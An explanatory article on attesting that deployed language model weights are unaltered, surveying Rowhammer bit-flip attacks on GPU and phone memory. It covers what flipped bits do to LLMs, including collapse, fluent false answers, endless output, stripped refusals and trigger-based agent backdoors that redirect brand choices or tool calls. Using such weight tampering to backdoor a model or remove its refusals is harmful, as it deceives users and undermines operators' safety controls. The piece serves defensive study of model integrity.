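# Checking that a deployed language model's weights have not been altered: attestation against backdoors and bit flips

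## What weight attestation is and whom it protects

Weight attestation is a way to check remotely whether a device still runs the model that was installed on it. For example, a company might put a language model on portable terminals that help customers in its shops. Strangers handle the terminals every day, and months after delivery nobody from the company has inspected their memory. The company has kept a clean copy of the model. It sends each terminal a challenge, and the terminal must return a response that only a device with unaltered weights should be able to give. *TrustSeed* (Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), an attestation protocol for language models, uses shop chatbots of this kind as its example.

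Owners accept the exposure because local models have advantages. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of 71 peer-reviewed works, list privacy, latency and bandwidth among the reasons for running a model entirely on the device. They also found that half of the proposed defences address theft of intellectual property, while about a quarter of the attack papers do. Attestation addresses a different risk, that someone changes the model and leaves it in place.

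### The model and two ways of altering it

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of transformer layers. Each layer combines the incoming numbers with its own weights and passes the result to the next layer. The weights, millions to billions of stored numbers, stay fixed after training. The intermediate numbers, called activations, depend on the input. The model uses the last set of activations to compute its output distribution, which gives a probability to every token that could come next (or, in a classifier, to every class). In exact arithmetic, the same input and weights always give the same activations and distribution, so an owner with a copy of the model can work out what a device running the unaltered weights should return.

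A bit-flip attack changes single bits of the weights in memory, usually by causing hardware faults. A backdoor attack changes the weights so that the model misbehaves when a chosen trigger appears in the input and behaves normally otherwise. Shop staff may well notice if a terminal starts producing nonsense, but they have little chance of noticing a backdoor before somebody uses the trigger. Looking at the weights directly doesn't help either. Google (2025), announcing a software library for signing models, called them "an uninspectable collection of weights". The owner can, however, compare the weights with a copy known to be good.

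### One round of attestation

The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, defines a general vocabulary for attestation protocols in *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. An Attester produces Evidence about itself, a Verifier judges the Evidence against Reference Values, and a Relying Party acts on the judgement. The Attester contains a Target Environment, which is examined, and an Attesting Environment, which examines it and signs the findings. Literature on language models more often calls the Attester the prover and the owner's clean copy the golden or reference model.

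| Role in RFC 9334 | Who or what fills it in the shop case |
|---|---|
| Attester | The terminal (the prover) |
| Target Environment | The weights in the terminal's ordinary memory |
| Attesting Environment | An isolated part of the terminal's processor |
| Verifier | The company's server |
| Reference Value Provider | The company, which holds the reference model |
| Relying Party | The company, which decides whether the terminal stays in service |
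| Endorser | Typically the manufacturer, which vouches that the isolated part can sign honestly |

One entity may hold several roles, and here the company holds three. This simplifies attestation, because much of the architecture exists to carry a verdict safely from a Verifier to a Relying Party elsewhere.

A round then goes as follows.

1. The verifier picks an unpredictable value, a nonce, and sends it to the prover. In some schemes the challenge also contains an input for the model or instructions on what to measure.
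2. The Attesting Environment reads the weights, or observes the model at work, and reduces the findings to something short. The usual choice is a digest, the output of a cryptographic hash function, which in practice changes whenever any input bit changes.
3. The Attesting Environment signs the measurement together with the nonce, using a key that the rest of the device cannot read, and returns the result.
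4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurement with the value it has computed from the reference model.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives a simple example of weight attestation. The protected hardware signs a hash of the weights along with the verifier's nonce. The verifier then traces the signature back to certificates from Intel and NVIDIA, confirms the nonce, and recomputes the hashes.

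An attacker who cannot forge a response might try to block it. In the scheme of Birkholz and colleagues, a Relying Party does not consider a device compliant until it has received a satisfactory result. If the company follows the same rule, it will suspect any terminal that does not respond, which limits what an attacker gains by blocking the response.

The nonce is there for freshness, the property that nobody could have computed or recorded the response before the challenge. Without it an attacker could record a good response on Monday, alter the weights on Tuesday and replay the recording from then on. But a nonce under a signature only dates the signature. The measurement beneath it may be much older, and Birkholz and colleagues warn of exactly this. Suppose the verifier sends the nonce at time *s* and judges the response at time *j*, both by its own clock, and the prover reports a delay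 *d* between producing the measured value and signing it. The test for a recent measurement is

(*j* − *s*) + *d* < threshold,

and it is worth something only if the verifier trusts the device to report *d* correctly.

*Trusted Model Environment* hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the digest for every later inference, so *d* grows for as long as the machine stays on. The model runs inside protected hardware, whose isolation should keep the weights intact during that time. On a shop terminal, where the weights are outside protected hardware, a reused digest would still match the expected value after the weights had been corrupted.

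Even with *d* at zero, the weights can change just after the response leaves the device. No protocol of this kind can prevent that, so an owner can only repeat the rounds often enough to make the gap between them tolerable. The verifier need not start every round itself. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) triggers rounds from a trusted timer inside the device and stops the model if no response arrives in the expected time. A device can also hold the right weights without using them. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes remote attestation as certifying what software a device has installed but guaranteeing nothing about what the device computes afterwards.

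### The isolated part of the processor

All of this assumes that the measuring code has not been tampered with. An attacker who controls the terminal's operating system also controls the programs that run on it, including the hashing program, and could make it return the digest of the clean weights while the model runs on altered ones.

The terminal therefore needs a trusted execution environment, or TEE. *RFC 9397*, by Pei, Tschofenig and colleagues, defines this as an environment that runs only authorized code and whose data cannot be read or tampered with by code outside it. A TEE also generally has a device credential that nobody can clone, which lets a verifier tell one terminal from another. The ordinary operating system and its applications make up the rich execution environment, usually called the normal world on Arm chips. *RFC 9397* gives cash machines and other devices that attackers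 can physically reach as typical places to use a TEE. It describes some of these devices as hybrids, where one party administers the ordinary system and a remote party administers the TEE. The shop terminal fits that description, so the company still controls the TEE even if an attacker has taken over the normal world.

Hardware enforces the boundary between the secure and normal worlds. Kiri and colleagues explain that, in the version of Arm's TrustZone for small microcontrollers, secure-world code defines at boot which memory regions are secure. Normal-world software cannot access those regions and can call secure code only at designated entry points.

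Attestation is difficult because the weights are usually too large for the TEE's secure memory. Zhang and colleagues put that memory at 10 to 32 MB for an on-device TEE such as TrustZone, and on the microcontrollers that Kiri and colleagues study it is tens of kilobytes. A model with eight billion weights at four bits each needs about 4 GB, or 125 times the larger TrustZone figure. The weights are therefore usually stored in the normal world, where the attacker can reach them, and the TEE has to check them from outside. It can read them into its small memory piece by piece, check a sample, or check something compact that depends on them, such as the model's output. This choice accounts for much of the difference in overhead and coverage between attestation schemes.

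### What the attacker can do

Alsharkawy and colleagues set out a threat model that suits the shop case well. Their attacker can modify the weights on the prover. They assume a backdoor attacker has full control over the system outside the TEE, since the attacker has to fine-tune the model. A bit-flip attacker needs no such access and works through hardware faults.

They also allow for an attacker who may hold a copy of the clean weights and may have computed correct answers in advance for likely challenges, which rules out the easiest checks. This is realistic because someone with the access to rewrite a terminal's weights can usually copy them first. A scheme therefore cannot rely on the model being secret. If the normal world supplies the answer, the attacker can compute it from the clean copy unless something in the challenge makes that impractical. TrustSeed makes secret, temporary changes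 to the weights in each round for this purpose.

The attacker cannot enter the TEE, interfere with computations inside it, reach the verifier, or read the encrypted traffic between the verifier and the TEE. The TEE runs computations correctly but has little memory.

Other work makes different assumptions about what can be trusted and what the attacker can do, so results do not carry over automatically. Zhang and colleagues trust the operating system, which notifies their checker when someone modifies the memory pages that hold the weights. Their adversary is a reseller who wants to run a different model on the vendor's hardware. Those notifications would be of little use against TrustSeed's backdoor attacker, who has full control of the normal world. Kiri and colleagues let the attacker control the normal world but exclude fault injection.

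TrustSeed's most doubtful assumption is that hardware faults can alter the weights without affecting the TEE. Alsharkawy and colleagues cite VoltJockey among their fault techniques, but its inventors published it as a way to break Intel's SGX, which is itself a TEE. Birkholz and colleagues count a TEE as a measure for "moderately protected" systems and mention resistance to fault injection only for highly protected systems with specialized hardware. The assumption may hold on a given chip, but it needs to be justified for that chip.

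### When the owner does the checking

In the shop case, the verifier already has the model, so the protocol doesn't need to hide the model from it. Alsharkawy and colleagues give two reasons why other researchers check only inputs and outputs: the model sits on a server that returns only answers, or the owner fears that a verifier with more access would extract the model. Neither reason applies when the verifier is the owner, so the protocol can read any weight or activation.

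Settings that lack this freedom show its value. Kiri and colleagues must consider a verifier who works with the thieves, so they design proofs that reveal nothing about the model beyond the result. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) works under the same constraint. *Sable* (2026) gives a client or auditor a cryptographic proof that a language model computed its output correctly, but every proof discloses a little of the committed data. After *T* proofs, the expected share of that data a client holds is 1 − e^(−153*T*/2²²). This share reaches one half after about 19,000 proofs, which is enough to recover every weight by linear algebra. As built, the system is therefore for models whose weights are already public. A company checking its own terminals can ignore this leakage.

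The owner can also work out the right answer to a new challenge by running its reference model. This takes modest extra work, because the owner must keep a reference for every deployed version and do the matching computation for each new challenge.

Weight attestation mainly protects the company that owns the model. The customer using the device receives no evidence about the weights. If an outsider tampers with the model, the customer benefits once the company notices and withdraws the device. If the company installs a worse model and updates its reference to match, every attestation round will still pass.

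### Integrity, ownership and safety

Attestation, as the term has been used so far, establishes integrity, meaning that the weights on the device equal those of the reference model. People easily confuse this with two other claims.

One purpose of attestation is to prove ownership of a model. AttestLLM serves hardware vendors who want only authorized models on their devices, and it checks for a watermark, a hidden signature that the vendor has embedded in the model. A watermark that is good for proving ownership survives changes to the model, which makes it poor at detecting them. Alsharkawy and colleagues raise a related objection to DeepAttest, an earlier watermarking scheme for neural networks. They point out that its watermark occupies only some of the weights, so an attacker can alter the rest undetected.

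The other is safety, the claim that the model behaves well. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes the claims that a model has a certain digest, that a certain process produced it, and that it has some property such as a benchmark score. A signature on the weights supports only the digest claim. Performance, fairness and robustness depend on training and data. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) point out in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors. If the reference model already contains a backdoor, a terminal with a perfect copy passes every round.

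Integrity can fail without any harm to safety, for example when a technician installs an approved update and nobody tells the verifier, or when a flipped bit never affects an answer. The company should still want the alarm, because it cannot quickly tell a harmless change to the weights from a dangerous one, but it can check definitively whether the weights match the reference model. A passed round shows only that they match, so its value depends on how carefully the company tested the reference model before it shipped the terminals.

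## How bits are flipped in a device's memory

A bit-flip attacker changes weights without permission to write to them. Most research on how this could happen concerns Rowhammer, a fault in ordinary memory chips that a program can trigger by reading certain addresses very quickly.

### Rowhammer

Phones, computers and graphics cards keep their working data in DRAM. A DRAM chip has rows of cells, and each cell holds one bit as an electric charge. To read any cell, the chip must activate the whole row, which copies the row into a buffer. The charge leaks away, so the hardware refreshes every row on a fixed schedule. In GDDR6, the memory on most of the graphics cards discussed below, it refreshes each row every 32 milliseconds.

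Activating a row also makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. If a program activates the same row many thousands of times before the next refresh, some neighbouring cells lose enough charge to read as the opposite bit. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that the smallest number of activations that flipped a bit ranged from 12,300 to 15,800 across four NVIDIA cards. The operating system's access rules don't prevent this, because the attacking program reads only its own rows and never writes to the victim's.

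Chipmakers responded with target row refresh, in which the memory chip uses sampling to identify the rows a program activates most and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. The sampler can track only a few rows, 16 in the GDDR6 chips that Lin and colleagues studied. Attackers therefore activate many decoy rows as well, until the sampler no longer tracks the row next to the bits they want to flip.

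Besides Rowhammer, an attacker can cause faults by briefly lowering a processor's supply voltage, which can make a circuit store a wrong value. On some chips, software with high privileges can do this. An attacker can also cause precise faults by opening the chip's package and aiming a laser at individual transistors, but has to take the device to a laboratory first.

### What the attacker needs

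The attacker has to run code on the machine that holds the model, but needs only ordinary user rights to do so. The code could come from another customer on a shared cloud GPU, or from an app on a shop terminal. It might even come from a web page, since Lin and colleagues cite earlier attacks on computers that ran from JavaScript in a browser.

One of a weight's bits must also be stored in a memory cell weak enough to flip. On one card, the RTX A6000, Lin and colleagues found about 114,000 such cells per gigabyte, or one bit in 75,000. If the four memory banks they tested are typical, a 4 GB model would cover roughly 460,000 weak cells. The attacker cannot choose where these cells are, and each usually flips in only one direction, so the bit must already hold the value that can flip. To hit a particular weight, the attacker has to influence where in memory the program puts it.

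### The file and the copy in memory

When a model starts, a program copies the weights from a file in storage into DRAM, and the processor works from that copy until the program stops. Rowhammer changes the copy. Ordinary inference doesn't write the weights back to storage, so the file stays intact, its hash stays correct, and a check at boot passes. A check at load also passes, even if it reads the copy in memory, because the attacker can wait until the check has finished.

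Refreshing the memory does not repair a flipped bit, because a refresh reads each cell and recharges it to whatever value it finds. The error lasts until something writes the weight again, usually at a restart. A restart also destroys the evidence, and an attacker who knows where the weak cells are can hammer them again if the weights return to the same place in memory. Lin and colleagues note that graphics memory is allocated reproducibly when one user has sole use of the card.

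A computer with a separate graphics card may hold a third copy of the weights, since the card has its own memory. Hashing the copy in main memory would not detect a bit flip in the card's memory. Phones and most small boards don't have this problem because their processor and graphics unit share the same DRAM.

Finding weak cells can take hours or days, but using them is quick. In the takeover attack described below, the last stage took Lin and colleagues 12 to 18 seconds on each of their four cards. An attack that fast can easily start and finish between two daily attestation rounds.

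### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores a few check bits with each block of data. The usual kind corrects any single flipped bit in a block and detects any two. The textbook version numbers the bits in each block and sets the check bits so that combining the position numbers of all the 1s with XOR (binary addition without carrying) gives zero. One more check bit makes the total number of 1s even.

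Suppose the bit at position 5 flips. The XOR now gives 5 and the number of 1s is odd, so the memory controller flips bit 5 back. If bits 3 and 5 both flip, the XOR gives 3 ⊕ 5 = 6, but the number of 1s is still even. The controller reports an error that it cannot correct. With three flips, at positions 3, 5 and 9, the number of 1s is odd again and

3 ⊕ 5 ⊕ 9 = 15,

which looks exactly like a single error at position 15. The controller "corrects" bit 15, logs a routine correction, and returns a block with four wrong bits.

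NVIDIA does not publish its error-correcting code, but Lin and colleagues inferred from the pattern of errors that it uses one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. (Detecting every double flip in that much data takes nine check bits, so either the inference is slightly off or some double flips go undetected.) They also observed a miscorrection of the kind just described on a real card. Three bits flipped, the card reported a corrected error and flipped a fourth bit, and the program kept running.

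Detected errors are less useful for altering a model quietly. On the cards that Lin and colleagues tested, a double flip kills every program on the card, which then needs a reset. Before that, the programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds and can use the corrupted data. That is long enough for a takeover but not for serving customers with a corrupted model.

The card also counts the errors it corrects, so an owner who sees a sudden rise may be able to tell that somebody is hammering the memory. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

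### Attacks on graphics cards, 2025 to 2026

In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar were the first to show Rowhammer flips in the memory of a graphics card, an RTX A6000 with GDDR6. They hammered four banks for 30 hours each and found eight flips. A single flip cut one model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. They found no flips on an A100, a data-centre card with a different type of memory, or on a laptop RTX 3080.

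The 2025 attack flipped few bits because it activated its target row only about 16,800 times in 32 milliseconds, barely more than it takes to flip the weakest cells. GDDR6 receives a refresh command about every 1.9 microseconds, and the attack activated the row once in each of these intervals.

On 9 July 2025, NVIDIA advised customers to protect themselves, mainly by turning on error correction, according to a news item that Nussbacher (2025) forwarded to a mailing list in *Nvidia warns its GPUs*. Many cards run without error correction because it slows them by up to 10% and uses about 6% of their memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) mentions two cloud providers that supply such cards with error correction off by default.

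Three further attacks became public in April 2026. Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, hammered the rows on both sides of the victim row and worked on several banks at once. They tested 25 cards, and nearly all of their A6000s were vulnerable. Wan, Guo and colleagues, in *GeForge*, also flipped bits on a consumer card. Tom's Hardware reports that they got 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an A6000.

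All three attacks flipped bits in the tables that translate a program's addresses into physical memory locations, not in a model. One wrong bit there can let a program edit its own tables and then read and write all the memory on the card and in the host computer. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) explains that the first two attacks need the computer's IOMMU switched off. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a card can reach. *GPUBreach* gains full control of the computer even with the IOMMU on.

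An attacker who can write anywhere in memory is no longer limited to weak cells and can replace any number of weights, including with backdoored ones. A verifier should therefore not assume that an attacker who starts with bit flips will change only a few bits.

Lin and colleagues then produced far more flips. They found that a graphics card merges repeated requests for the same row when they come from one group of threads, so they spread the requests over several groups. They also found that the memory chip's defence acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals. Their pattern hammers the target for five intervals, uses the sixth for decoys, and reaches up to 110,000 activations between refreshes. Over 24 hours per bank, on four banks per card, it produced from 18,192 flips on the RTX A4000 to 94,389 on the RTX A5000.

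Their comparison of the attacks on the same model of card shows the size of the jump.

| Attack | Flips per bank, RTX A6000 | What the researchers did with a flip |
|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | 2.0 | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GeForge, by Wan and colleagues | 2.2 | Took over the computer, IOMMU off |
| *GPUBreach* | 5.6 | Took over the computer, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer, by Hu and colleagues | 94.8 | Took over the computer, IOMMU off |
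| GPUThor, by Lin and colleagues | 14,311 | Took over the computer, error correction on |

(Hu and colleagues themselves report an average of 129 flips per bank.)

Error correction stops the first four attacks. With error correction off, Lin and colleagues counted 387 places on their four cards where two bits flipped within the same 16 bytes, and two places, both on the A5000, where three bits flipped. They could turn error correction on only for the A6000, the one card in their own laboratory. With it on, they recorded 94 uncorrectable errors in four of that card's memory banks, about one an hour, and one silent corruption.

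That was enough to take over a computer. Without error correction, the whole attack took 1.1 minutes on the A6000. With error correction, finding usable flips took about four days, and the attack itself took under two minutes. A four-day search is an obstacle for a customer at a shop terminal, but not for an app that stays installed for months.

Error correction makes it much harder to alter chosen weights, because only silent corruption changes a weight and leaves the model running. One spot with silent corruption in four memory banks might mean a hundred on the whole card, but a single event is poor evidence for any rate. Even with a hundred, the attacker would have little choice of which weight to change.

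NVIDIA updated its guidance in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for scientific research, NVIDIA recommends using error correction together with the IOMMU and advises against treating error correction as a complete fix. The combination blocks some of the demonstrated attacks, but Lin and colleagues used the silent corruption to gain full control with both protections on. They plan to publish their code.

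### Phones and small boards

These results do not apply directly to the devices that most need attestation, or even to all graphics cards. Lin and colleagues got no flips from a range of other cards, including the A10, which also uses GDDR6. They suggest that those cards may have different defences or may not be vulnerable at all.

Phones and NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers used in robots, have low-power memory called LPDDR. Its cells are, if anything, easier to disturb than those in ordinary computer memory. Hu and colleagues cite measurements in which flips appeared after about 139,000 activations in DDR3 (an older type of computer memory), 10,000 in its successor DDR4, and 4,800 in LPDDR4. Lin and colleagues list published Rowhammer attacks on mobile devices going back to 2016. An owner therefore has no good reason to assume that a phone is safe.

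The number of flips an attacker could cause on a particular terminal depends on the defences in its memory chips and on how quickly its processor can hammer them. Neither can be determined from the GDDR6 figures, and Lin and colleagues did not test a Jetson board. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* includes Jetson among the products on which NVIDIA recommended error correction in 2025, but that recommendation does not show how many flips are possible on one. To find out, a company would have to hammer a few of its own terminals.

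Sims writes in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that there are no reports of Rowhammer being used outside the laboratory, which would include attacks on deployed models. This is only modestly reassuring, because a restart erases the evidence.

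## What a few flipped bits do to a language model

The harm from a flipped bit depends heavily on the number format used to store the weights. A flip can multiply a weight by an enormous factor in one format but leave it within its normal range in another.

### One weight in three formats

Take a weight of 0.02. FP32, the standard 32-bit floating-point format, has a sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. If *E* is the exponent field read as a whole number and *m* is the fraction in the mantissa, the stored value is

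(−1)^*s* × 2^(*E* − 127) × (1 + *m*).

A weight of 0.02 has *E* = 121 and *m* = 0.28, since 2⁻⁶ × 1.28 = 0.02. In binary, 121 is 01111001. Flipping the first bit raises *E* to 249, which multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, to about 6.8 × 10³⁶.

FP16 has only five exponent bits and subtracts 15 instead of 127. The same flip takes *E* from 9 to 25, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, to about 1,311. BF16, another common 16-bit format, keeps all eight exponent bits of FP32 and shortens the mantissa, so the factor is 2¹²⁸ again. For a weight between 1 and 2, the flip sets every exponent bit to 1, which encodes infinity or "not a number" (NaN). A NaN usually spreads through every calculation that uses it.

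Flipping other bits changes the weight far less. Flipping the sign bit turns 0.02 into −0.02, and flipping the last mantissa bit in FP32 changes the weight by about two billionths.

Small devices often store weights as 8-bit integers (INT8) and multiply them by a step size shared by a group of many weights. The top bit counts as −128 and the other seven as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The integer 5 is 00000101, and flipping its top bit gives −128 + 5 = −123. If the largest weight in the group is 0.5, the step is 0.5/127, or about 0.0039. The integer 5 then stands for roughly 0.02, and the flip turns it into −0.48. The error is large, but other weights in the group may well have similar values.

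### How attackers choose a bit

An attacker with a copy of the model can work out in advance which bits to flip. The attacker first defines a loss, a number computed from the model's output that measures progress towards the goal. The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. For a small change Δ*w*,

change in loss ≈ gradient × Δ*w*.

A flip is therefore likely to do damage only if the weight has a large gradient and the flip changes its value a lot. In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) showed how much the second factor matters. The top bit in the 4-bit format they attacked holds only the sign. Flipping 500 of these bits had no noticeable effect, but 40 flips ruined the model's accuracy when they chose the bit that changed each weight most.

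*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) scores each weight by multiplying the size of its gradient by the largest change that a permitted bit flip can make to it. A flip is permitted only if it keeps the weight between the smallest and largest values in its layer, which avoids numerical errors and defeats any check for extreme weights. Suppose a layer's weights run from −1 to 1 and one FP16 weight is 0.5. Flipping its top exponent bit would give 32,768, which is out of range. Flipping its sign gives −0.5, a change of 1, and no other permitted flip moves the weight further, so its score is the size of its gradient times 1.

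Scoring every weight would take too long, so Guo and colleagues sort each layer's weights by gradient and stop scoring once no remaining weight could enter the top 100. For Qwen3-14B, which has more than 14 billion weights, they computed 15,569 scores. The scoring formula is only reliable for small changes, so they then try each of the top 100 flips on the model and keep the most damaging. The whole search took 18 minutes on one data-centre graphics card.

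A random flip usually does less harm. In FP16, ten of every 16 bits belong to the mantissa, and flipping one of them changes a weight by at most half. Most weights also have small gradients. Across seven models in BF16 and INT8, Guo and colleagues found that even among the 100 best candidate bits, at most 62 could collapse a model alone. When they attacked only the 8-bit weights, they often found just one or two.

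In the floating-point format BF16, one of each weight's 16 bits is the top exponent bit, and flipping it turns almost any small weight into an enormous one. *BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a few arbitrary flips were often enough to turn a model's output into NaN. An attacker may therefore break a model by flipping bits at random, but has to choose them carefully to do anything subtler.

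### Collapse

An attacker's simplest aim is to make the model useless. GenBFA, a 2024 attack by Das and colleagues, needs three bit flips in an 8-bit LLaMA-3-8B. According to Xu and colleagues, the attack cut accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 67% to zero. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 12.6 to 470,000.

SBFA can break a model with a single bit flip. When Guo and colleagues tested it on seven models with BF16 weights, one flip cut each model's accuracy on 100 MMLU questions to zero. Guessing would score about 25%, so the models had stopped giving usable answers. The 8-bit weights were somewhat harder to attack, and in three of 14 tests no single flip was enough.

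Many of the critical bits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were in one weight matrix near the start of the model. When Guo and colleagues excluded that matrix from the search, they found 18 more single flips that worked, most of them in the layer before it. An owner therefore can't solve the problem by protecting only that matrix.

### Fluent but wrong answers

Earlier attackers had damaged a model by making it worse at predicting text, which also raised its perplexity and produced gibberish. Xu and colleagues separated accuracy from fluency. They recorded the model's answers to two simple questions and removed the prepositions, conjunctions and other function words. For a question about the world's tallest mountain, the remaining key words included "Everest" and "Himalayas". They then searched for flips that reduced

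(total probability of the key words)² + perplexity,

where the total runs over every position in the answer. The first term suppresses the correct content and the second keeps the text readable.

Flipping fifty bits in an 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cut its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 65.7% to 7.6%. The altered model named Mauna Kea as the tallest mountain. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate how natural the model's text sounded, and the score fell from 66.0 out of 100 before the attack to 63.0 after it. Text produced after GenBFA, another attack, flipped the same number of bits scored zero.

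That score makes the attack look stealthier than it is. Xu and colleagues told the judge to be as generous as possible and to ignore whether the text was correct or coherent, so even meaningless sentences could earn 60 to 80 points. When asked for the boiling point of water, the attacked model replied that it was looking for a simple answer of around three numbers. A filter for garbled text probably wouldn't flag that reply, though a customer would notice something wrong.

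### A chosen wrong answer

In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) tried to make a model give particular false answers to two questions and otherwise behave normally. Their loss rewarded the words of the false answer. Before choosing each flip, they measured its effect on unrelated text or exam questions and avoided flips that did too much damage there.

Flipping four bits made an 8-bit Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison as the first American president and Chimborazo as the highest mountain. Across three models and two number formats, the attack took 3 to 14 flips. The false answers had to be fairly plausible to the model from the start. When Guo and colleagues tried the invented answers "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon", they needed 32 flips and did more damage to the rest of the model.

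Even with plausible answers, the side effects look larger than the "almost no or minor degradation" the paper describes. The attacked Qwen3-8B scored 48% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, whereas Xu and colleagues measured 70.9% for a clean 8-bit copy. The two groups may have run the test differently, since the attacked model beat Xu's clean copy on two other benchmarks. But a gap of more than 20 points suggests the flips also damaged the model's recall of other facts.

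### Output that does not stop

A language model normally finishes an answer by producing an end-of-sequence token. Yan and colleagues make that token improbable, so that the model keeps writing and wastes time and computing power. The final layer gives every token a score by multiplying the last activations by that token's own row of weights. Yan and colleagues flip bits only in the row for the end token. For any two other tokens *i* and *j*, the ratio of their probabilities is

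P(*i*) / P(*j*) = e^(score of *i* − score of *j*),

which does not involve the altered row. The model's relative preferences among ordinary words therefore stay the same, and the text remains fluent.

In each of ten models, flipping one to four bits in the 8-bit weights made at least 90% of responses run to the 2,048-token limit. Llama-3-8B's responses normally averaged 260 tokens, but after one flip, its responses to all 100 test prompts reached the limit. When asked for the capital of France, the altered model correctly answered Paris and then praised the city repeatedly. A grammar checker found only about two errors per 100 words in such output, although any customer would notice the repetition.

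Mixture-of-experts models have another weak point, the router, which picks a few of the small networks, called experts, in each layer to process each token. In *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the router picks some experts mainly when the model is about to stop. They measured how much more often it picked each expert for end tokens than for other tokens. For each expert with a large difference, they flipped three bits in the router's weights so that the router would pick that expert less often.

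On Mixtral-8x7B, six flips lengthened the output on a news-classification task by 202% on average, and 111 flips lengthened it by 2,510%. Accuracy was 83.8% before the attack, 84.0% after six flips and 80.0% after 111. The 5,912% in the paper's abstract comes from switching experts off by hand. The method can also fail conspicuously, as it did on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where 120 flips pushed perplexity above five million on two tasks, so the output was gibberish.

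### Lost refusals and manipulated agents

Other attackers remove the model's refusals but leave its abilities mostly intact. PrisonBreak, published by Coalson and colleagues in 2024, mainly targets exponent bits in 16-bit weights. Xu and colleagues report that three flips in LLaMA-2-7B cut refusals by 86% while the model kept 98% of its accuracy on harmless tasks. A user who makes only harmless requests would have little reason to suspect an attack.

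Agents, which use a language model to carry out a task in several steps and call outside tools, give attackers more to manipulate. In *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an attack called Flip-Agent and tested it in a simulated online shop. The attack was meant to make the agent recommend a chosen brand in response to a trigger word such as "sneakers", so it is also a backdoor. With 50 flips in 8-bit models, the attack succeeded between 92.6% and 99.2% of the time. Without the trigger, the agent gave the same answer as the unaltered version at least 90% of the time.

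The attack was less reliable when the trigger appeared only in an intermediate result, such as a list of products a tool returned. Success rates then ranged from 22.2% to 94.4%, probably because these inputs are much longer and the trigger has less influence. In a third version, Wang and colleagues tried to change which tool the agent called while keeping its final answer the same. They succeeded in 67.3% to 100% of triggered cases, depending on the model, and the final answer matched the clean agent's at least 90% of the time. An attacker could use this to send a shop's queries to a different service without changing what the customer sees.

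### From a list of bits to real memory

| Attack | Example model and format | Flips | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBFA | LLaMA-3-8B, INT8 | 3 | Collapse |
| SBFA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, BF16 | 1 | Collapse |
| SilentStriker | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, INT8 | 50 | Readable but mostly wrong answers |
| TFL | Qwen3-8B, INT8 | 4 | Two chosen false answers |
| BitHydra | Llama-3-8B, INT8 | 1 | Output runs to the limit |
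| Groundhog | Mixtral-8x7B | 111 | Much longer output |
| PrisonBreak | LLaMA-2-7B, 16-bit | 3 | 86% fewer refusals |
| Flip-Agent | AgentLM-7B, 8-bit | 50 | Trigger selects the brand |

Most of these results come from changing the weights in software. The papers on SBFA, SilentStriker, BitHydra and Flip-Agent report no bit flips in hardware, and Lin, Zheng and colleagues state that they did not flip bits on a live system. These experiments show what would happen if attackers could flip the right bits, but not how often they could do so.

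TFL comes closer to a real attack. Guo and colleagues set up Rowhammer on an old desktop computer with 8 GB of DDR3 memory and found about 5.5 million weak cells, split almost equally between those that flip from 0 to 1 and those that flip from 1 to 0. The operating system manages memory in pages, typically of 4 KB (32,768 bits). If the weak cells were spread evenly, about 84 physical pages would have a cell that flips in the required direction at any given position. The attacker needs to get the page containing the target weight into one of those 84. Guo and colleagues describe a technique for doing this, but they don't report how often the complete attack succeeded.

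An attack that needs one flip is easier to carry out than one that needs 50, because each additional flip requires another weak memory cell in the right place. The attacker also has some choice of which bit to flip, because SBFA often finds dozens of bits in a BF16 model that would each be enough.

### Why watching the output is not enough

Staff would notice the gibberish that GenBFA causes, but subtler attacks produce errors that look like a language model's ordinary mistakes. Even the unaltered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that Xu and colleagues tested got about a quarter of its TriviaQA questions wrong, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of tampering.

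A targeted attack is also hard to find by sampling conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 involves the attacker's chosen subject and staff read 100 conversations a week, they would see an affected one every two years on average, and they would still have to recognise that the answer was wrong. If the attacker changed only the agent's choice of tool, the conversation might contain nothing wrong.

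Xu and colleagues say that defenders turned to monitoring outputs because scanning billions of weights takes too many resources on a small device. Their experiments show that output monitoring can fail, but do not measure the resources a scan would need.

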